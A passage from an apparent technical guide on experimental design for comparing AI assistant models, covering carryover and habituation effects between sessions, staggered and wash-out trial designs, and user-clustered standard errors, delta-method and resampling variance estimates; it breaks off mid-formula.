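The *skilling effect*, λ<sub>t</sub>, is the difference that a history with B makes to a session on A. Wang and Baiocchi introduce it to test whether people lose skills when they rely on an algorithm. If doctors who have had advice for months do worse without it than doctors who never had it, λ<sub>t</sub> is negative. For a company comparing two models, it shows what would happen if the company launched B and later had to go back to A. It also measures how strongly earlier B sessions contaminate the A sessions in a trial.

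The signs of the immediate and habituation effects can suggest what to fix. If B is worse at first but improves with use, users may need training or a simpler interface. If B is better at first but the benefit fades, users may have started to trust it too much, or to ignore it. Either change could produce the same numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users as well.

### What session-level coin flips measure

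In the earlier example, a company's model A solves 60% of sessions. Suppose model B adds 2 percentage points immediately, and 4 more if the user's previous session was also on B, perhaps because people learn from one good session how to phrase the next request. What they learn could help only if they are on B again, or it could help on either model.

| Previous session | Present session | Success if the lesson helps only on B | Success if it helps on both |
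|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60% | 60% |
| A | B | 62% | 62% |
| B | A | 60% | 64% |
| B | B | 66% | 66% |

In both stories, from the second session on, users who always have B succeed 66% of the time and users who always have A succeed 60%, so the global effect is 6 percentage points.

Suppose the company flips a coin to assign each session to A or B. Half of the B sessions follow an A session and half follow another B session, so their average success rate is (62 + 66) / 2 = 64%. In the first story, the A sessions average 60%, so the measured difference is 4 points. In the second, the A sessions average (60 + 64) / 2 = 62%, so the measured difference is only 2 points, because B sessions also raise the success rate of the A sessions that follow them.

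When only the previous session matters and a share *p* of sessions runs on B, the expected result is

δ + p(Δ − λ).

In the first story, δ = 2, Δ = 4 and λ = 0. In the second, λ = 4, so the habituation and skilling effects cancel. A cautious rollout that gives B only 10% of sessions makes the first result worse. The trial then shows 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 points, because hardly anyone gets B twice in a row.

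The error can also favour the new model. Suppose sessions on B score 2 points higher than sessions on A, but lose 3 points if the user's previous session was also on B, perhaps because people stop checking its answers. Switching every session to B then has a global effect of 2 − 3 = −1. In a trial that randomises sessions equally, on average half of B sessions follow another B session, so the estimated effect is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and the company would launch a model that makes its product worse.

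In these examples, an analyst could recover the right answer by comparing sessions in the last row of the table with sessions in the first. That uses only half the data, and it works only because nothing before the previous session matters. If habits build up over ten sessions, the analyst needs users who had ten sessions in a row on one model, and assigning sessions by coin flip produces almost none. The comparison is still a useful check, because if B's advantage clearly depends on which model the user had last time, the overall result is not a good guide to what would happen at launch.

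### How general the bias is

Wang and Baiocchi prove a general version of this result. Suppose outcomes always rise, or always fall, with the number of times a person has received the algorithm's advice, counting the present decision. If a trial assigns each decision separately, includes at least two decisions per person and allows every possible sequence of assignments, its simple difference in averages is a biased estimate of the global effect.

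If outcomes rise with past use, a trial that assigns advice separately for each decision will understate the difference between a full launch and no use at all. People who get advice on the current decision have had less of it in the past than they would after a full launch, so their results are too low. People who don't get advice on the current decision have had more of it in the past than they would if nobody used it, so their results are too high.

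They also calculate the size of the bias for people who agree with an algorithm more often the more they have used it. In a long trial, the estimate falls short of the global effect by about

(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β,

where *p* is the share of decisions with advice, μ is how often the advice is right and β is how much constant past use raises the probability of agreeing with it. If half the decisions come with advice, the advice is right 80% of the time and constant use raises agreement by 20 percentage points, the shortfall is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points. When people instead learn to ignore an algorithm because of its mistakes, the trial overestimates the global effect, provided the algorithm is right more than half the time.

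All 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review included people who used the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after it was gone. Researchers assigned single decisions in 52 trials, and in 46 of those each person had a shuffled mixture of assisted and unassisted decisions, the design most exposed to this bias. These counts are approximate because an AI tool did the screening and first classification, and Wang had to correct its entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials.

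Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, that it recommends one particular decision and that people don't influence each other. Wang and Baiocchi say that large language models fall outside this setting, because these models write free text that depends on what the user asks and can adapt to the user as they gather context. The case in which person and model adapt together is left to future work.

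The four comparisons still make sense for an assistant, since each needs only a history of assignments and an outcome, but their interpretation changes. With memory switched on, B in a user's tenth session is a different system from B in the first, so the habituation effect combines what the user has learned with what the assistant has stored. If the company also retrains B during the trial, users who reach their tenth session in different weeks have used different models.

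### Keeping users on one version

The simplest remedy is to assign users rather than sessions. In the worked example, this gives the right answer of 6 points from the second session on. The average over all ten sessions is lower, (2 + 9 × 6) / 10 = 5.6, because nobody has used B before the first session. When people take months to change their habits, the early sessions can dominate a two-week trial.

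Assigning by user also doesn't remove the effects of use before the trial. Every user starts with habits and stored notes from A, the current model. Randomisation balances these between the groups, but the notes may suit A better than B. The trial then compares staying with A to switching to B, and B's disadvantage may disappear once people have used it for a while.

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes further problems that arise in longer trials. Some users lose the browser cookies that identify them, groups change as some users leave, and metrics can mean different things in the short and long run. When a search engine's results get worse, for example, people have to search more at first, but later they give up on it. Similarly, an assistant that needs three attempts to fix a formula may look popular because users have to keep asking.

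A company can easily check whether users are still adapting. In *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), Microsoft splits each user's time in the trial into two halves and tests whether the difference between versions changes from one half to the other. On the news site msn.com, the extra clicks from one new version declined significantly. Microsoft usually runs the trial longer if it finds such a change.

The weakness of this check is that the effect may change for reasons unrelated to habit. Wang and Baiocchi's formulas show why. Nobody has a history at the first session, so Δ<sub>1</sub> = 0 and

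τ<sub>t</sub> − τ<sub>1</sub> = (δ<sub>t</sub> − δ<sub>1</sub>) + Δ<sub>t</sub>.

The global effect can grow because people get used to B, or because B suits late September's tasks better than August's, even for first-time users.

### Separating habit from the calendar

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this problem for Google's search ads. They wanted to know whether showing people poor ads would gradually teach them to ignore all ads. Seasonal changes and updates to other parts of the system often had larger effects than this learning, and they found it practically impossible to correct for these changes with statistical models.

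Their first solution was to give both groups the same version after the trial. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced during the trial. If the company uses A for this period, the difference is the skilling effect. However, this method gives no result until the trial ends, which can take months.

Their second solution gives results while the experiment is still running. One group of users has B throughout. The company draws a second group afresh each day from a large pool of users who otherwise have A, and gives them B for that day. On any given day, both groups use the same version at the same time of year and differ only in their past use of B, so comparing them isolates the habituation effect. If the company draws 1% of the pool each day, a typical member spends less than one day on B in three months.

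Google compared ten changes to its ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level roughly along an exponential curve, with most of the change coming early. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, largely because of such studies. A short trial would have favoured more ads, because the extra revenue comes at once and people take time to lose interest.

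The main drawback is time, since a typical study lasted about three months. Cursor might release hundreds of versions of its model in that period. A company could instead study a feature that lasts across several versions, such as longer answers. The method also can't separate learning by the user from learning by the assistant. Someone who has B for a single day brings notes the assistant wrote under A, whereas a permanent B user has notes written under B. To study people's habits alone, the company would have to switch off the assistant's memory in both groups.

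Comparing only the daily group with ordinary A users can be more precise, but it can't detect learning, so the extra precision is of little use if the company wants to know the global effect. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that, for groups of equal size, drawing new users every day gives a less variable estimate than keeping the same ones. If analysts adjust for a week of data from before the trial, which works only with fixed users, the fixed group is more precise for trials of up to 11 days in the paper's example, and the daily group is more precise for longer ones.

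### Staggered switches

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design that estimates all four effects in one trial. Some people stay on A, some stay on B, and others switch from A to B or from B to A at a randomly chosen point. Ordinary stepped wedge trials, which are common in hospitals, include only switches to the new treatment.

With ten sessions, there are nine possible times to switch in each direction, so the company needs 20 groups. If it divides its 2,000 users equally, each group has 100 people. At the fifth session, the relevant groups are:

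- 600 users who have had only B so far;
- 600 users who have had only A so far;
- 100 users who have just switched to B;
- 100 users who have just switched to A.

The global effect is the difference between users who have had only B and those who have had only A. The immediate effect is the difference between users who have just switched to B and those who have had only A. The habituation effect is the difference between users who have had only B and those who have just switched to it. The skilling effect is the difference between users who have just switched to A and those who have had only A.

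By the tenth session, only 200 of the 2,000 users have stayed on one model throughout, whereas ordinary user assignment would still use all 2,000 to estimate the global effect. Wang and Baiocchi calculate unequal group sizes that limit the worst-case error, with more people in the groups that switch late, but this only reduces the problem.

In their simulations, if past use strongly increases people's agreement with the algorithm, the staggered design has a smaller typical error for the global effect than a coin flip for each decision once about 175 people take part. If the influence is weak, it needs about 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89. In a small trial of professionals, coin flips may therefore give an estimate closer to the truth, because it is more precise despite its bias. There is less reason to accept that bias when an assistant has a million users.

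In Wang and Baiocchi's model, everyone makes one decision at each point in time, but users of an assistant choose how often they open a chat. If more people come back after using B, the people who reach a tenth session on B differ from those who reach it on A. Switching everyone in a group on a fixed date and analysing all its members, including those who stopped using the assistant, avoids this problem.

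### Wash-out gaps

Another remedy is to give each user both models in long blocks and discard the sessions just after a switch. Medical researchers call the discarded period a *wash-out*. In the worked example, a user could have five sessions on A and then five on B, or the reverse. If the company discards the first session of each block, every remaining session follows another on the same model, and the measured difference is the correct 6 points. The company loses 20% of its data but can still compare each user's sessions on A with the same user's sessions on B.

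If the influence lasts three sessions instead of one, the company has to discard six of the ten. It usually doesn't know how long the influence lasts. Google's exponential curves suggest that the influence may fade gradually. If an old habit halves in strength each week, a sixteenth of it remains after four weeks.

Waiting also works only for effects that fade, such as a habit of writing long requests, which a user may gradually lose. A saved note stays until somebody changes it, code stays in the project, and a trial should not rely on a student forgetting how fractions work. For effects that last, a company would have to reset the memory, start a new project, or assign each user to one version for the whole trial.

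### Why single turns answer another question

If a company assigns each reply to a model separately, one model often continues a conversation that the other has already shaped. With an equal split, only one in sixteen five-reply conversations would come entirely from one model. The company also records success only once per conversation and has no obvious way to divide it among the replies.

Fresh and Shin (2026) illustrate the underlying difficulty in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* with a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot. A therapist assigned to the rude one calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Both were in the same condition, but their own behaviour helped create very different conversations.

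Fresh and Shin distinguish the effect of a chatbot's *policy*, the full set of rules by which it responds to whatever the user writes, from the effects of the opening message, one message in the middle, a feature such as rudeness, and the whole conversation as it happened. Randomly assigning a model for a whole conversation identifies the effect of the policy, which is what a company chooses when it launches a model. It doesn't identify the effect of rudeness, because the amount of rudeness also depends on the user.

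Assigning single turns instead tests which model should write the next reply in a conversation that A and B have produced together so far. This is useful to a company building a system that switches between a cheap and an expensive model during a conversation. It is little help in predicting the effect of replacing A with B, because B would then have written the earlier questions too, and users would have answered differently.

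### Airbnb's finding of no carryover

Zhang and colleagues report no carryover when Airbnb randomised individual searches, but by carryover they mean the influence of one experiment on the next when the two run back to back. They don't test whether one search affects the same person's next search, so their result doesn't show that companies can safely randomise single sessions with an assistant.

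Their design also leaves little carryover for such a test to detect. Airbnb blends the results of both ranking algorithms into one list, and the coin flip for each search decides only which algorithm goes first when their suggestions differ. Everyone sees results from both algorithms in every search, so nobody builds up a history with just one. An assistant usually can't blend two models like this, so a user who gets B three times in a row has a different history from one who gets A each time. Zhang and colleagues give no estimate of carryover or margin of error, so it is unclear how small an effect they could have detected.

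Airbnb's second method assigns each user to one algorithm and shows them only that algorithm's results. Each experiment has its own salt, and Zhang and colleagues again found no influence between consecutive experiments. This finding does apply to assistants, because it depends on how users are assigned and not on what they are searching for.

In the second method, Airbnb also works out what the algorithm that the user doesn't see would have recommended, and both algorithms use the same record of the user's recent behaviour. When one algorithm was much better at using this record, it gained an unfair advantage from clicks and bookings that the other had led to. Zhang and colleagues name this as the main reason some of their results disagreed with ordinary A/B tests. Assistants could have the same problem if two models share a memory, because the model that uses it better would benefit from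 notes that the other wrote.

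## Standard errors when one user contributes many sessions

Assigning whole users to one model prevents most contamination in a trial, but it makes the estimate less precise. Ten sessions from one person provide less information than ten sessions from ten people, since someone who writes vague requests will often fail with either model. An analyst who treats the sessions as independent will report a standard error that is too small.

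Suppose the company from the earlier example assigns 1,000 users to each model, and each user holds ten sessions. Model A solves 60% of its 10,000 sessions and model B solves 62%. If the analyst treats all sessions as independent, and uses 60% for both models to keep things simple, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0069,

or 0.69 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point gain by this standard error gives z = 2.9. If the models were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would turn up in about 0.4% of trials, so the result looks convincing.

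### The design effect

If a fifth of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between users, the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.2, and users' individual success rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points around the average of 60%.

Write σ² for the variance of one session's outcome, here 0.24, and *m* for the number of sessions per user. Two sessions of the same user have a covariance of ρσ². The sum of one user's outcomes contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so its variance is

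mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With *K* independent users in a condition, the variance of the grand total is *K* times as large. Dividing by (Km)² gives the variance of the success rate:

σ²/(Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the one the analyst used above. The second is the *design effect*. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) works through the two extremes. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the sessions are independent. If ρ is 1, all of a user's sessions have the same outcome, and the variance depends only on the number of users.

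In the example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 0.69 to 1.16 points, and z falls from 2.9 to 1.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the trial no longer rules out that B is slightly worse. If the company compared two identical models and used the naive standard error, it would find a "significant" difference about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

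Recruiting more users reduces the standard error much more than waiting for more sessions. Doubling the number of users lowers it from 1.16 to 0.82 points, while doubling the sessions per user lowers it only to 1.07. Even with unlimited sessions from the same 2,000 users, it would stay above 0.98.

Even a small ρ can greatly increase the variance if people use the assistant a lot. The Bing Copilot users whom Hicke and Tomlinson followed held about 68 conversations each, and with that many conversations per user, a ρ of 0.02 would more than double the variance.

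People also differ in how much they use an assistant. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) derives a version of the formula that allows for this. It replaces *m* with an average taken over sessions, counting for each session how many sessions its user has. If half the users have 2 sessions and half have 18, the mean per user is still ten, but the average session comes from a user with 16.4. The design effect rises to 4.1 and the standard error to 1.40 points, provided heavy and light users are equally successful. In three samples of Facebook data, the average observation came from a user with 18.5 to 35.5 observations, depending on the sample. A few extremely heavy users cause further problems, described later.

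### The sandwich formula

The design effect is useful for planning a trial, but Deng, Knoblich and Lu say it has limited practical value for analysing one, because real users differ in how many sessions they have and how much their outcomes vary. Most analysts instead use a cluster-robust standard error, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

The calculation starts from each session's *residual*, which is its outcome minus the average for its condition. If the average is 60%, a solved session has a residual of 0.4 and an unsolved one has −0.6. The analyst adds up each user's residuals and then squares the total. Someone who solved nine of ten problems has a total of 9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 3, which gives 9 when squared. The naive method squares each residual before adding, which gives only 1.8. The difference comes from the products of residuals from different sessions, which capture the correlation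 within the user.

For a user who solved exactly six of ten, the residuals sum to zero, so the clustered figure is 0, while the naive figure is 2.4. If sessions were independent, the two methods would agree on average across users. With ρ = 0.2, the clustered figure averages 6.72 and the naive one 2.4. Their ratio, 2.8, is again the design effect.

Statistical software usually does this as part of a regression, with the formula

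(X′X)<sup>−1</sup> [Σ<sub>i</sub> X<sub>i</sub>′e<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>′X<sub>i</sub>] (X′X)<sup>−1</sup>.

The matrix X has one row per session. The first entry in each row is 1, and the second is 1 for model B and 0 for model A. X<sub>i</sub> holds the rows of user *i*, and e<sub>i</sub> holds that user's residuals. The two outer factors, which depend only on the number of sessions under each model, turn totals into averages. The middle factor adds up residuals within each user and multiplies the sums. It leaves out products of residuals from different users because the formula treats users as independent. Statisticians call this a *sandwich estimator* because the same factor appears on both sides of the middle one.

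For a comparison of two models, the variance of the difference simplifies to

Σ<sub>i</sub> (S<sub>iB</sub>/N<sub>B</sub> − S<sub>iA</sub>/N<sub>A</sub>)².

Here S<sub>iB</sub> is the sum of user *i*'s residuals from sessions on B, S<sub>iA</sub> is the same for A, and N<sub>B</sub> and N<sub>A</sub> are the total numbers of sessions on B and A. When the company assigns whole users, one of the two sums is zero for each user. In the example, the 2,000 users contribute an average of 6.72/10,000² each, which adds up to 0.000134. The square root is 0.0116, or 1.16 points.

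If the company assigns whole workspaces, these formulas use the workspace instead of the user. Colleagues then share a condition, so the analyst also has to allow for correlation between their sessions.

### The delta method

Companies that run many online experiments often compute the same standard error another way. A success rate per session is a ratio of two totals, solved sessions over all sessions, and both totals vary with which users are in the group. Write T<sub>i</sub> for the number of sessions that user *i* solved, N<sub>i</sub> for the user's number of sessions, N̄ for the mean of N<sub>i</sub> and *r* for the success rate. The *delta method* replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation, which gives

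Var(r) ≈ [Var(T) − 2r Cov(T, N) + r² Var(N)] / (K N̄²).

The last two terms in the brackets correct for unequal use. Suppose every user solved 60% of their sessions, but some held five sessions and others 50. The number of solved sessions would vary a lot between users, although the success rate would not. With T = 0.6N, the three terms cancel and the variance is zero, as it should be.

The expression in brackets is the variance of T<sub>i</sub> − rN<sub>i</sub>, a user's successes minus the number expected at the average rate. This difference is also the sum of the user's residuals, so the delta method and the sandwich formula are calculated from the same quantity. Deng, Lu and Qin (2021) prove in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* that the two methods give exactly the same result for trials that assign whole clusters. Economists had favoured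 the sandwich formula, while online experimenters had favoured the delta method.

Small differences can remain because some programs divide by the number of users and others by that number minus one. In a simulated example with 100 clusters, the choice changes the variance by 2%. With 1,000 users per condition, the change is 0.1%.

The delta method suits large companies because it needs only a few totals per condition, which separate servers can compute and then add together. It also gives standard errors for relative changes, such as the 3.3% gain from 60% to 62%. Dividing the difference's standard error of 1.16 points by 60 gives 1.93%, but this treats the 60% baseline as exact. The delta method allows for uncertainty in the baseline and gives 1.97%. The difference between the two standard errors grows with the size of the gain.

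### Resampling whole users

The *bootstrap* estimates a standard error by recomputing the result on many altered copies of the data. Bakshy and Eckles describe a version that suits repeated use:

1. Give each user a random weight, for example 0 or 2 with equal probability, and apply it to all of that user's sessions.
2. Recompute the difference between the models with these weights.
3. Repeat this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

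A user with weight 0 drops out of that round, and one with weight 2 counts twice. All of a user's sessions must get the same weight, because giving each session its own would make the bootstrap treat sessions as independent and reproduce the naive 0.69. A server doesn't need to store the weights, since it can generate them by hashing user identifiers, much as it assigns conditions.

Bakshy and Eckles used Facebook data to make 500 comparisons between groups that had received identical treatment. With two weeks of search data, weighting each observation separately produced a statistically significant difference in nearly half of the comparisons. Giving all of a user's observations the same weight brought the rate close to the intended 5%.

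The bootstrap also works for statistics with no convenient sandwich formula, such as an average that leaves out extreme values. It can be slow for percentiles, which companies use to track their slowest responses, because each round has to sort the data again. Deng, Knoblich and Lu offer a faster method. For the 95th percentile of response time, the analyst marks each reply as above or below the estimated percentile, then uses the delta method to estimate the uncertainty in the share of replies below it. If that share could plausibly be between 94% and 96%, the response times at those two percentiles form the confidence interval. In simulations, this was about 20 times faster than the bootstrap and as accurate with 1,000 or more users.

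Sessions from different users can also be correlated if they involve the same content. Thousands of Facebook users see the same advertisement, and thousands of students may bring the same exercise to a tutor. If the new version helps with some exercises and hurts with others, the result depends partly on which exercises came up. In one of Bakshy and Eckles's simulations, where the treatment affected some advertisements more than others, a 95% interval that accounted only for correlation within users contained the true value 87.5% of the time. Multiplying each user's random weight by a random weight for the advertisement made the intervals slightly too wide. An A/A test can't reveal this problem, because two identical versions have the same effect on every exercise.

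### Re-drawing the assignment

A *permutation test* measures how large a difference the random assignment alone could have produced. It assumes the *sharp null hypothesis*, which is that every session would have had the same outcome whichever model its user got. Under this assumption, the analyst can randomly reassign users to models, relabel their sessions and recompute the difference between the groups.

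In the example, the analyst randomly reassigns the users 9,999 times, putting 1,000 in each group. About 840 of these draws would give a gap of 2 points or more in either direction. The real assignment counts as one more draw, so the p-value is about 841/10,000, or 0.08, which is consistent with the clustered z of 1.7.

The new draws have to follow the same procedure as the original one. If the company assigned users but the analyst shuffles single sessions, only about 40 of the 9,999 draws will reach 2 points and the p-value will wrongly fall to 0.004. If the company drew separately within each country or assigned whole workspaces, the analyst has to do the same.

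The test relies on the random assignment rather than a large-sample formula, which makes it attractive for small trials. But it tests the sharp null hypothesis that the model has no effect on any user. A model that helps half of its users and harms the other half equally violates this hypothesis even though its average effect is zero, and the simple test may then reject too often if the treatment and control groups differ in size. Dividing each difference by its own clustered standard error largely fixes this in large trials.

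### When each session gets its own draw

If the company assigns sessions instead, users act as their own comparison. Suppose each user's ten sessions are split evenly, five on A and five on B. A skilled user raises the success rate of both models equally and so has no influence on the difference. Only the variation within users remains, which is a share 1 − ρ of the total:

√(2 × 0.24 × (1 − 0.2) / 10,000) ≈ 0.0062.

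The standard error is 0.62 points when the company assigns sessions and 1.16 points when it assigns whole users. To get the smaller standard error by assigning users, the company would need 7,000 people instead of 2,000.

Flipping a coin for each session loses part of this gain, because some users get seven sessions on A and three on B. Their skill then counts more for one model than for the other. These imbalances are random and tend to cancel across users, so the plain difference has a standard error of 0.69, the same as if all sessions were independent. Comparing sessions only within each user can lower this to about 0.65. The company can also avoid most of the imbalance by pairing each user's sessions and flipping a coin to decide which of the two runs on B.

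None of these standard errors reveals contamination. If carryover biases the comparison, as in the earlier example, repeated trials could produce similar estimates that are all wrong by about the same amount.

When users are assigned, the two groups contain different people, so the analyst can use the delta method to compute a variance for each condition and add them. The method needs a change when sessions are assigned, because the same people then appear in both groups and the effect of their skill partly cancels in the comparison. Deng, Lu and Litz (2017), in *Trustworthy Analysis of Online A/B Tests*, simulated an A/A test that assigned single page views. The true standard error was 0.007, but adding the two variances gave 0.017. The sandwich formula above avoids this mistake by including both S<sub>iA</sub> and S<sub>iB</sub> in the same bracket, and is equivalent to the general formula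 they recommend.

They also compared the methods on 120 real A/A tests of the calling app Skype. The app fetched its condition about once an hour and could delay switching, so the unit of assignment fell somewhere between the user and the call. For the share of dropped calls, a 5% threshold should have flagged about six tests. Treating calls as independent flagged 19, adding the variances of the two conditions flagged two, and the general formula flagged five. Chance could explain the result of two, but 19 is too many. The general formula is useful here because the analyst doesn't need to know how the app drew its conditions.

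### When clustering by user is still necessary

Many online experimenters follow a rule of thumb that the units a company assigns can be treated as independent. A company that assigns sessions would then use the simple session-level formula. Deng, Lu and Litz show that this rule is exactly right only if the new version has the same effect on everyone. If effects differ between users, a user's sessions also share that person's response to the new version, which doesn't cancel in the comparison the way their shared skill tends to.

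Economists have also debated when to cluster standard errors. The usual justification for clustering is that outcomes within a group are correlated. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, ask why researchers then adjust for correlation within US states but not within genders, where outcomes are also correlated, and why they don't adjust in fully randomised experiments.

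Abadie and colleagues argue that a standard error should depend on what researchers would draw again if they repeated the study, not on this correlation. Researchers would redraw the people in the sample and the assignment to conditions. This gives three cases for a trial of an assistant.

- If the company assigned whole users, the analyst should cluster by user.
- If it assigned single sessions and the trial included everyone the claim is about, there is no need to cluster, however strongly a user's sessions correlate.
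- If it assigned single sessions but the claim also covers other people, the analyst should cluster by user, unless the effect is the same for everyone.

In the last case, a different sample of users would respond differently to B. Suppose the effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points. When each user's sessions are split evenly, this adds 0.10²/2,000 to the variance of the estimate, and the standard error rises from 0.62 to about 0.66. If the 2,000 people in the trial were half of everyone the company cared about, only half of the extra variance would apply, and the standard error would be about 0.64.

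| How sessions were assigned | Claim about these users only | Claim about future users |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split within each user | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Coin flip, compared within users | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Coin flip, plain difference | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The data can't show which column is right, because they contain no information about people outside the trial. An earlier version of the paper (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 equal groups. A treatment adds one unit to everyone's outcome in half of the groups and subtracts one in the other half. The researchers randomly sample 1% of the people and assign the treatment person by person. The ordinary standard error is 0.007, and 95% intervals based on it contain the true average effect of zero 95% of the time. Clustering by group gives a standard error of 0.051, about seven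 times as large. But if the 100 groups were a random sample from 1,000, the larger figure would be correct, and an analyst would see the same data either way.

Deng, Lu and Litz show the opposite error with a hypothetical example. To estimate the average height of pupils in 20 schools with different shares of boys and girls, they sample 200 pupils from two of them. An analyst who treats the pupils as independent gets 95% intervals that contain the true 20-school average only 75% of the time. The same intervals would be valid for the average height in the two sampled schools.

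### Should analysts cluster by default?

Economists are often advised to cluster standard errors whenever doing so changes them, and to cluster at a high level of aggregation. Abadie and colleagues quote a 2015 survey by Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller, who describe a consensus "to use bigger and more aggregate clusters when possible", as long as enough clusters remain. The reasoning is that overly large standard errors only make researchers cautious, while overly small ones lead to false discoveries.

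Abadie and colleagues reply that excessive caution can make confidence intervals much too wide. They estimated how earnings differ between people with and without some college education in a US census sample of 2.6 million people. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. Their own method, which accounts for the sample already including every state, gave 0.0035. Confidence intervals based on the clustered figure would be almost eight times as wide as necessary.

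That method has to estimate the effect within each cluster, so it needs many observations of both conditions in each one. It would suit a trial that randomises sessions inside a few dozen large customer organisations. It is much less suitable when the clusters are users with ten sessions each, and it offers no improvement if everyone in a cluster gets the same condition.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists treating dependent observations as independent among the field's common failures. Lin accepts several remedies, including cluster-robust standard errors and resampling whole clusters, and asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation. Without those two numbers, readers could not properly check most trials of deployed assistants.

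The disagreement matters less for these trials than for US states, because unnecessary clustering inflates the standard error more when clusters are larger. A user has ten or 100 sessions, while a state has tens of thousands of people in the census sample. In the table above, clustering by user when it isn't needed adds 0.03 or 0.04 points to the standard error. Not clustering when the company assigned whole users gives a standard error of 0.69 instead of 1.16. A company also usually wants to know how future users will fare. Clustering by user is therefore a sensible default, even when the company assigns sessions.

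The same argument doesn't justify clustering at ever higher levels. Suppose the company assigns sessions by coin flip in 20 equally large countries, and B's effect varies between countries with a standard deviation of 5 points. Clustering by country would raise the standard error from 0.69 to about 1.3 points. The larger figure is appropriate if the company wants to predict B's effect in countries where it hasn't launched yet, but far too large if these 20 countries are its whole market. With only 20 countries, the clustered standard error is also unreliable.

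### Averaging over sessions or over users

Clustering by user changes the standard error but not the estimate. The estimate depends on whether the analyst averages over sessions or over users, and the two averages can have opposite signs when some users have many more sessions than others.

Imagine an assistant with just two users. Ana holds 90 sessions and Ben holds ten.

| | Solved with A | Solved with B | Effect of B |
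|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 90 sessions | 54 (60%) | 63 (70%) | +10 points |
| Ben, 10 sessions | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) | −30 points |
| Average over sessions | 62% | 68% | +6 points |
| Average over users | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

B solves six more problems in total, but the average user's success rate falls by 10 points. Both numbers are correct, but a company that pays staff to handle each unsolved problem may care more about the total, while one that worries about losing occasional users may prefer the average across users. The company should choose its measure before the trial so that it can't later pick whichever one favours the new model.

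The two averages need different calculations, which *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments (2024)* sets out for trials that assign whole clusters. To average over users, the analyst computes each user's success rate and compares the two groups with the ordinary formula, because each user now contributes one number. To average over sessions, the analyst weights users by their number of sessions and uses a cluster-robust standard error. When every user has ten sessions, both methods give 1.16 points.

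An analyst can also switch from one average to the other without noticing. Su and Ding (2021), in *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments*, compare regressions of individual outcomes, cluster averages and cluster totals. They show that when clusters differ in size, regressing cluster totals estimates the plain average over individuals, but regressing cluster averages doesn't. With many clusters, regressing totals is also more precise than regressing individual outcomes. Adjusting for pre-trial information can improve precision further.

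*Mixed-effects models*, which estimate a separate level for each user, can cause the same confusion. Deng, Knoblich and Lu simulated 1,000 users, in which light users succeeded about 30% of the time, medium users 50% and heavy users 80%. The average over sessions was 66.7%, and the delta method recovered it. The mixed-effects model gave 54.7%, which lies between that average and the roughly 49% that weighting all users equally would give. The model gives heavy users some extra weight, though less than in proportion to their sessions, so the paper's explanation that it weights all users equally is not quite right. The model's standard error was accurate, so an analyst could not have told from the output that it was not estimating the average over sessions.

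The average over sessions can also mislead if the new version changes how many sessions people hold. Deng, Lu and Litz assume that it doesn't, and they advise against using such a metric for decisions if it does. Suppose B leaves success rates unchanged at 60% for Ana and 80% for Ben, but Ben now holds 90 sessions instead of ten. The average over sessions rises from 62% to 70%, while the average over users stays at 70%. A company that reports success per session should therefore also report sessions per user for each model.

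## Simulations and re-analyses: when the usual standard errors fail

About one in 20 correctly calculated 95% confidence intervals misses the true value. The true value is unknown in a real trial, so researchers check this rate by simulating thousands of trials, or by comparing groups of real users who all got the same version. Standard errors clustered by user do well in these checks when a trial has many users with similar numbers of sessions. They do much worse when there are few clusters, or when a few clusters are very large.

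### False positives in Facebook's logs

Bakshy and Eckles made the 500 comparisons described earlier by hashing Facebook users into 100 groups, comparing the groups in pairs, and repeating this with ten salts. A typical group in the search data had about 900,000 people, yet ignoring the clustering still gave false positives nearly half the time after two weeks. That rate implies a design effect of about 8, which adding more users of the same kind wouldn't lower.

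The naive confidence intervals became less accurate as the data covered more days, because the number of observations per user grew roughly in proportion. Clustering only by item, such as the advertisement or search result, also often gave too many false positives.

The risk of a false positive also grows when a company tests several versions at once. Experiments on one Facebook platform compared an average of 3.7 new versions with the existing one. With four independent comparisons and an actual false-positive rate of 5% for each, a company has an 18.5% chance of at least one false positive. If the rate is 20% for each, the chance is 59%.

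### Unequal use in the worked example

The company's 2,000 users held ten sessions each, which gave a design effect of 2.8 and a standard error of 1.16 points. Suppose instead that 200 people hold 70 sessions each and the other 1,800 hold three or four. The total is still 20,000 and the mean is still ten, but the standard deviation of sessions per user is now 20. The *coefficient of variation*, CV, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 2. With *m* as the mean number of sessions per user, the design effect becomes

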